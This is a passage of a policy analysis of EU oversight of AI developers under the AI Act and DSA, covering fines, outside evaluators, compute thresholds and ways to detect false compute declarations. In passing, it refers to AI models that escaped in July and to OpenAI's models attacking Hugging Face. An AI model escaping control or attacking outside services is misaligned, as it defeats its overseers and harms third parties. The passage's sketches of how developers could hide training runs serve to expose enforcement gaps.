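| Data access for researchers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | 1% of income or turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | No procedure or maximum |
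| Supervisory fee | Yes | No |

The AI Act is stronger than the DSA on access to the system itself. The DSA doesn't specify what "access" to an algorithm means, while the AI rules list the weights, the source code and the running system. The AI Office should therefore be able to request access without arguing each time about what it includes.

The AI Office's power is weaker over almost everything other than the model itself. Without a right to enter the developer's offices, inspectors depend on the company to show them the right model and the complete documents. Article 75 provides a partial exception. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and EU product law allows such authorities to make unannounced visits. Officials could use this to enter the offices of a company that sells a chatbot, but only to check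 the chatbot's compliance, not to investigate an unreleased model.

The Commission could arrange something like continuous monitoring. The implementing regulation has a rule for sending the Commission information "in real or near real-time", which might be used for reports on how a model behaves after release. But the rule covers only how the data is sent, not when the Commission can demand it.

The missing daily penalty makes a refusal easier to sustain. At the DSA rates in the table, the total for defying a formal demand for information passes the AI Act's 3% maximum after $d$ days, where

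$$0.01 + \frac{0.05}{365}\,d = 0.03 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 146$$

So the possible penalty is larger under the AI Act for nearly five months, after which the DSA penalty is larger and grows every day. A developer that badly wanted to keep its weights private might accept a single fine, although the Commission could then send a new demand and fine it again. The implementing regulation mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor the AI Act explains how to impose them, a gap Uuk pointed out in the draft.

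The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not close these gaps. Their main effect was to postpone most duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. The Commission's annotated version of Article 92 marks no changes, and its July regulation describes the power to fine in the original terms. The Commission had also proposed using the amendments to put AI systems built into designated platforms under the AI Office, but that proposal concerns finished products rather than the evaluation of models.

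### Outside evaluators and the Illinois audit law

The EU's closest equivalent to an audit of AI models is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Transformer, 27 companies had signed it by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Companies that do not sign have to find another way to show that they comply.

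Companies that sign the safety chapter must test a model for systemic risks themselves and also have independent outside evaluators do so. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and the company must give them enough access, information and time.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a company avoid outside evaluation by setting terms no good evaluator would accept.

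Developers choose and usually pay their evaluators, as platforms do their auditors under the DSA, so the AI Office has started to define which evaluators count as qualified and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office discussed a system for scoring evaluators with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. Evaluators would have to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A public score would help outsiders spot a weak evaluator, which is hard to do with DSA auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of the high scorers.

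In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on a more ambitious method, the embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should see unreleased models, incident records and logs of internal use, and what they should be free to publish. An embedded evaluator might have learned about the July escapes from those records instead of waiting for the company to report them. But evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may come to share the developer's view of the risks, which is presumably why the call also asks about rotation and cooling-off periods.

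Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. No other US state law had required this. The yearly audit takes place even if a company releases nothing new, whereas the Code ties outside evaluation to particular models and their risks.

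The two arrangements could work well together, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its safety procedures all year and an evaluator can find out whether the model is dangerous. If the Illinois auditors look only at procedures, they will probably repeat the pattern of the DSA audits and produce many findings about paperwork but few about the system itself.

In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society and two other organizations argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the AI Office to be able to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations of its own and, if necessary, fines.

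### ChatGPT under two laws

ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine in August 2026, will be the first AI product subject to both systems. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives OpenAI's DSA compliance deadline as the end of December, while Slaughter and May gives it as January 2027.

OpenAI must complete its first assessment of systemic risks by that deadline, when its duties to reduce those risks and give researchers access to data also begin. The first audit is due around the turn of 2028. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the audit or the risk assessment until about three months later, so the public may not see either before then.

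Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI avoids some duties that apply only to platforms, such as running an internal system for users' complaints about moderation. But OpenAI also doesn't get the platforms' "safe harbour", which shields companies from liability for what their users post (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

According to Stan, the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the conversational part. That line will be hard to draw in practice. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and ChatGPT searches the web and summarizes the results. The user then asks whether to double the dose, and the model replies without searching. The second answer is the dangerous one, but OpenAI could argue that only the first counts as search. The user has no reason to notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine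 (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

Within the search function, the audit could cover the model that writes the answers. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess how its algorithms contribute to systemic risks, and the model is one of those algorithms. The auditor could test whether ChatGPT gives false information about an election or tells a 14-year-old how to hide an eating disorder. It could also ask for OpenAI's own test results and check whether its safeguards work as well in Maltese as in English.

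The audit would not normally cover a model that OpenAI has not released, or an OpenAI model that another company uses in its own product. It also would not cover whether a thief could steal the weights, or how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. The AI Office is responsible for those questions, and its powers do not depend on how many people use the service.

According to the AI Act's preamble, if a designated platform or search engine contains an AI model, the Commission should presume that the company meets the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk management, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This spares companies from assessing the same risk twice, but it could also leave the model unexamined. An auditor may decide that the model itself is a matter for the AI Office, while the AI Office, with about 40 people to examine every major developer,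 presumes that the DSA audit has dealt with it.

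## Checking computing power: what the platform cases do not cover

Anyone in the EU with a phone can test TikTok's feed, but using a finished AI model gives only a rough idea of how much computing power went into training it. The training may have ended months earlier on another continent. No DSA case has had to deal with this problem. The AI Act has rules on training compute, but they rely almost entirely on what developers declare.

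### The threshold and the duty to notify

Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used a total of more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

Developers should usually know before training starts whether a model will exceed the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company has to plan a large run and reserve the chips in advance, so it should estimate the total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company notifies the Commission, giving the figure and the method behind it. Otherwise, it has to keep monitoring how much compute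 it actually uses.

A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it cannot cite its own safeguards as the reason. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The DSA also starts from a number that companies report about themselves, their user count. Market-data firms can estimate that number from outside, but outside estimates of training compute depend heavily on what the developer has disclosed.

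### Whether the threshold is still in the right place

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

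The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act don't seem to have changed the figure either. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, lists 11 changes, none of which concerns the figure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the existing duties on general-purpose models continued without delay.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a pool of outside experts who produced six studies on general-purpose models and contributed to the guidelines. In the study on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP. They think the present threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator could not properly examine every model it covers. Their forecasts of how many models would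 exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which is a good reason to raise the threshold regularly. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a higher threshold could miss a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and let the Commission designate smaller ones individually. That seems sensible, but it depends on about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit noticing which smaller models should be designated.

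Some researchers object to compute thresholds altogether. Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and ability was becoming unpredictable, because small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that the link has weakened. Some newer models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, which a count of training compute does not include. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model is trained, since nobody can test it until then.

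### What counts as training

Under the guidelines, a company must count any computing that improved the model, including later fine-tuning. If it trains on artificial text that it generated privately, it must also count the computing that produced the text. For example, if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model from which a smaller model learns, a technique called distillation.

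If the teacher's compute is left out, a company could spend $10^{26}$ FLOP on a teacher, use it only in-house, and sell a smaller model whose own total of $9 \times 10^{24}$ would not trigger the presumption. The AI Act may not cover the teacher either if the company never puts it on the market. The Commission could still designate the smaller model for its abilities, but it would first have to learn about them.

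An inspector may also need the records of several models to check the total computing power for one, because the AI Act's preamble counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data, and the Commission followed the preamble. Erben and colleagues would generally have left this out, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which passages a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them.

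### Estimating one training run

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it trains on). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the model.

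As an illustration, take an invented company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The second method uses the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the length of the run in seconds, $H$ each chip's top speed and $U$ the share of that speed it achieves on average. If the company has 16,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and they achieve 40% of that, the run takes

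$$L = \frac{3.6 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 65 \text{ days}$$

The run passes the EU threshold after 18 days. If the company counted its two-week notification period from that day and used all of it, the training would be about half finished when it notified the Commission.

The invented run is close to Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 chips. Erben and colleagues estimated that run's training compute at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the short formula and $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

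To check the two estimates, an inspector would need different records.

| Quantity | Value in the illustration | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | Description of the model's architecture, checked against the saved weights |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | Dataset statistics and training logs for each phase |
| Chips | 16,000 | Cluster inventory or cloud contract |
| Top speed | $10^{15}$ operations a second | Manufacturer's datasheet and the number format used |
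| Share of top speed achieved | 40% | Performance logs |
| Length of run | 65 days | Job logs or cloud invoices |

Each row can be misleading if accepted without checking. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the company's model had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion per token, the true figure would be $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well under the threshold. Chips also run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so using the wrong speed from the datasheet would roughly double or halve the result.

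The JRC study prefers the hardware method as the main one because it works for any training technique and companies are usually less protective of their chip use than of their model designs and data. Full records would be unmanageable, though, because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The study therefore suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip.

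The study nevertheless recommends requiring developers to report both estimates. The Commission lets them choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is understandable for an estimate made before training, but a company could calculate $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith, therefore not notify the Commission, and then use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$.

### How a mismatch could expose a false declaration

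Suppose the invented company wants to avoid the extra duties and declares 3.9 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The first formula then gives $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. But the cluster records still show 16,000 chips in use for 65 days. At top speed, they could have done about $9.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that time, so the declaration implies that they achieved only

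$$U = \frac{9.4 \times 10^{24}}{9.0 \times 10^{25}} \approx 10\%$$

Large language models usually train at 20% to 60% of their chips' top speed. The inspector would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. They may have been working on another project or sitting idle, and the job logs should show which.

It is less clear how big a mismatch should count as suspicious. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible mismatch. The company in the illustration would pass that test, since its two estimates differ by a factor of 3.8. A regulator could instead ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds a factor of two. Some honest companies would then have to answer an extra letter, a small burden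 compared with the cost of training.

A more careful company would falsify both sets of records. If it declared 3.9 trillion tokens and a run of 17 days, the two methods would agree almost perfectly. The study acknowledges that comparing a company's documents with each other cannot catch this. As with X's advertising archive, the inspector would need evidence that the company had not supplied, here from a cloud company, a chip seller, an electricity supplier or an employee.

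Neither formula helps if the inspector doesn't know that a training run took place. A company could train a model in an undeclared data centre and report nothing.

### Evidence from outside the company

Electricity use is hard to hide and fairly easy to measure. If each chip in the illustration draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses about 22 megawatts. Over 65 days that comes to 35 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 9 for the falsely declared 17 days. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which is useful for a third estimate, although the figure still comes from the developer.

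The EU's energy efficiency rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The site in the illustration would be far above that threshold. But an annual total for a whole site does not show how much energy a single training run used, and the rules do not apply to a data centre in Texas.

Cloud companies have much better records. They already track which chips each customer uses and for how long, in order to bill customers and monitor performance. A customer using tens of thousands of chips connected by a fast network for two months is probably training a large model. In 2025, Erben and colleagues considered such workload checks technically feasible. They are harder legally, because the Commission can send AI Act information requests only to the developer, and cloud companies may resist anything that breaches their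 customers' confidentiality.

A developer could also split a training run between cloud companies. If the 65-day run moved between four of them, spending about 16 days with each, each company would see roughly $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and none would see the run pass the threshold. To catch this, a regulator would need the cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and would then have to add up each customer's use across the companies.

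A register of chips or large clusters would help find undeclared sites. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second. That limit would be much too high for the EU's purposes, because a cluster at the limit could pass the EU threshold in under three days. The cluster in the illustration has only about a sixth of that capacity. To catch every site able to pass the EU threshold within 90 days, a register would have to start at about 3,200 chips of the kind in the illustration.

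A regulator could fill the register from public announcements, companies' reports and chip sellers' records of large sales. Only a few companies own clusters this large, which makes the register easier to fill. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but would use them only on companies suspected of persistent fraud because these methods are so intrusive.

Site visits could confirm what a register lists. An inspector can count the chips, identify their type and read the electricity meter. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. A visit also reveals little about what the chip was doing months earlier, so the inspector still needs the logs to find out.

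The most ambitious proposals would build the logging into the chips. In a system Shavit proposed in 2023, inspectors would regularly check the chips' logs, and regulators would track chips through the supply chain so that none went missing. This system could reveal both false declarations and undeclared runs. But the technology was not available when the JRC study appeared in 2025, and using it fully would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate.

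Some clues require no access to hardware. Since more compute generally produces better models, a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. This is weak evidence, because the developer may have found a more efficient method. Employees could also report a false declaration, and EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act. What an employee knows directly, such as that the run lasted 65 days, might be more useful than any of the estimates.

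All of this would take more staff than the AI Office has. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Comparing two estimates takes relatively little staff time, and the AI Office can already ask for the necessary documents.

### Whether EU officials could enter a data centre

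Both laws let officials enter business premises in some circumstances, but neither clearly lets them enter a data centre to check a compute declaration.

The DSA's inspection power could extend to the company that hosts a platform's servers, but only over a suspected breach of the DSA, which has no rules on training compute.

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office its own detailed inspection power. Under Article 75a of the EU AI Act, officials can enter an operator's "business premises, land or property located in the Union", copy data, question staff and seal rooms. National police can help if the company resists. The AI Office can also order the company to keep records. A data centre owned by a developer in Finland would seem to be covered.

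But Article 75 of the EU AI Act limits these powers to finished AI systems such as chatbots, now including those that are part of a designated platform or search engine. The duty to report training compute applies to the model, so the inspection power probably does not cover it.

Officials inspecting a chatbot might still come across proof of a false compute declaration. Article 75a limits the use of such information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include the rules on models. But officials must tell the company what the inspection is about, and a court would probably object if the chatbot were only a pretext.

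Officials may also have no right to inspect the building where a developer's chips are housed if the developer rents them from a cloud host. The building belongs to the host, and the AI Act's definition of an "operator" includes developers, importers and distributors, among others, but does not mention cloud hosts.

The inspection power is also new. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on the procedure for fines and other enforcement against AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

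The European Commission can also demand access to a model's hosting infrastructure during an evaluation, but this does not give officials a right to enter the premises. The model may also have been trained on different machines.

### Hosting the hardware or only the users

If the 16,000 chips in the illustration were in Finland, the EU could write the missing powers into law. It could require the site's owner to register the chips, keep workload records and admit inspectors assisted by Finnish police. The electricity supplier would also be subject to EU law. These powers would apply even if the company never sold the model in Europe or used it only for its own research.

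The main drawback is that a developer that disliked the inspections could build its next cluster outside the EU, which would then lose both the investment and the chance to inspect the cluster. The risk is smaller if the region has something developers cannot easily find elsewhere, such as cheap power that is available immediately.

If the chips were in Texas, EU officials could not enter the site without American consent. The US government's support for X in court suggests that consent would be hard to get. The EU would have to rely on documents from the developer, which must appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere, and on the threat of fines or a ban on selling the model. That threat works wherever the chips are, but only against a company that wants European customers, and it does little to uncover an undeclared training run.

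The EU is mostly in this weaker position. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, and so are most chip sellers. An agreement with the host countries would be the most complete solution. Even without one, the EU could encourage developers to ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance, as the study suggests. The AI Office could go further and prioritise evaluating models whose developers provide no such proof. This would give honest developers a reason to get the records, and European officials would not need to enter data centres abroad.

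This would be much less effective for a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be confirming its own declaration.
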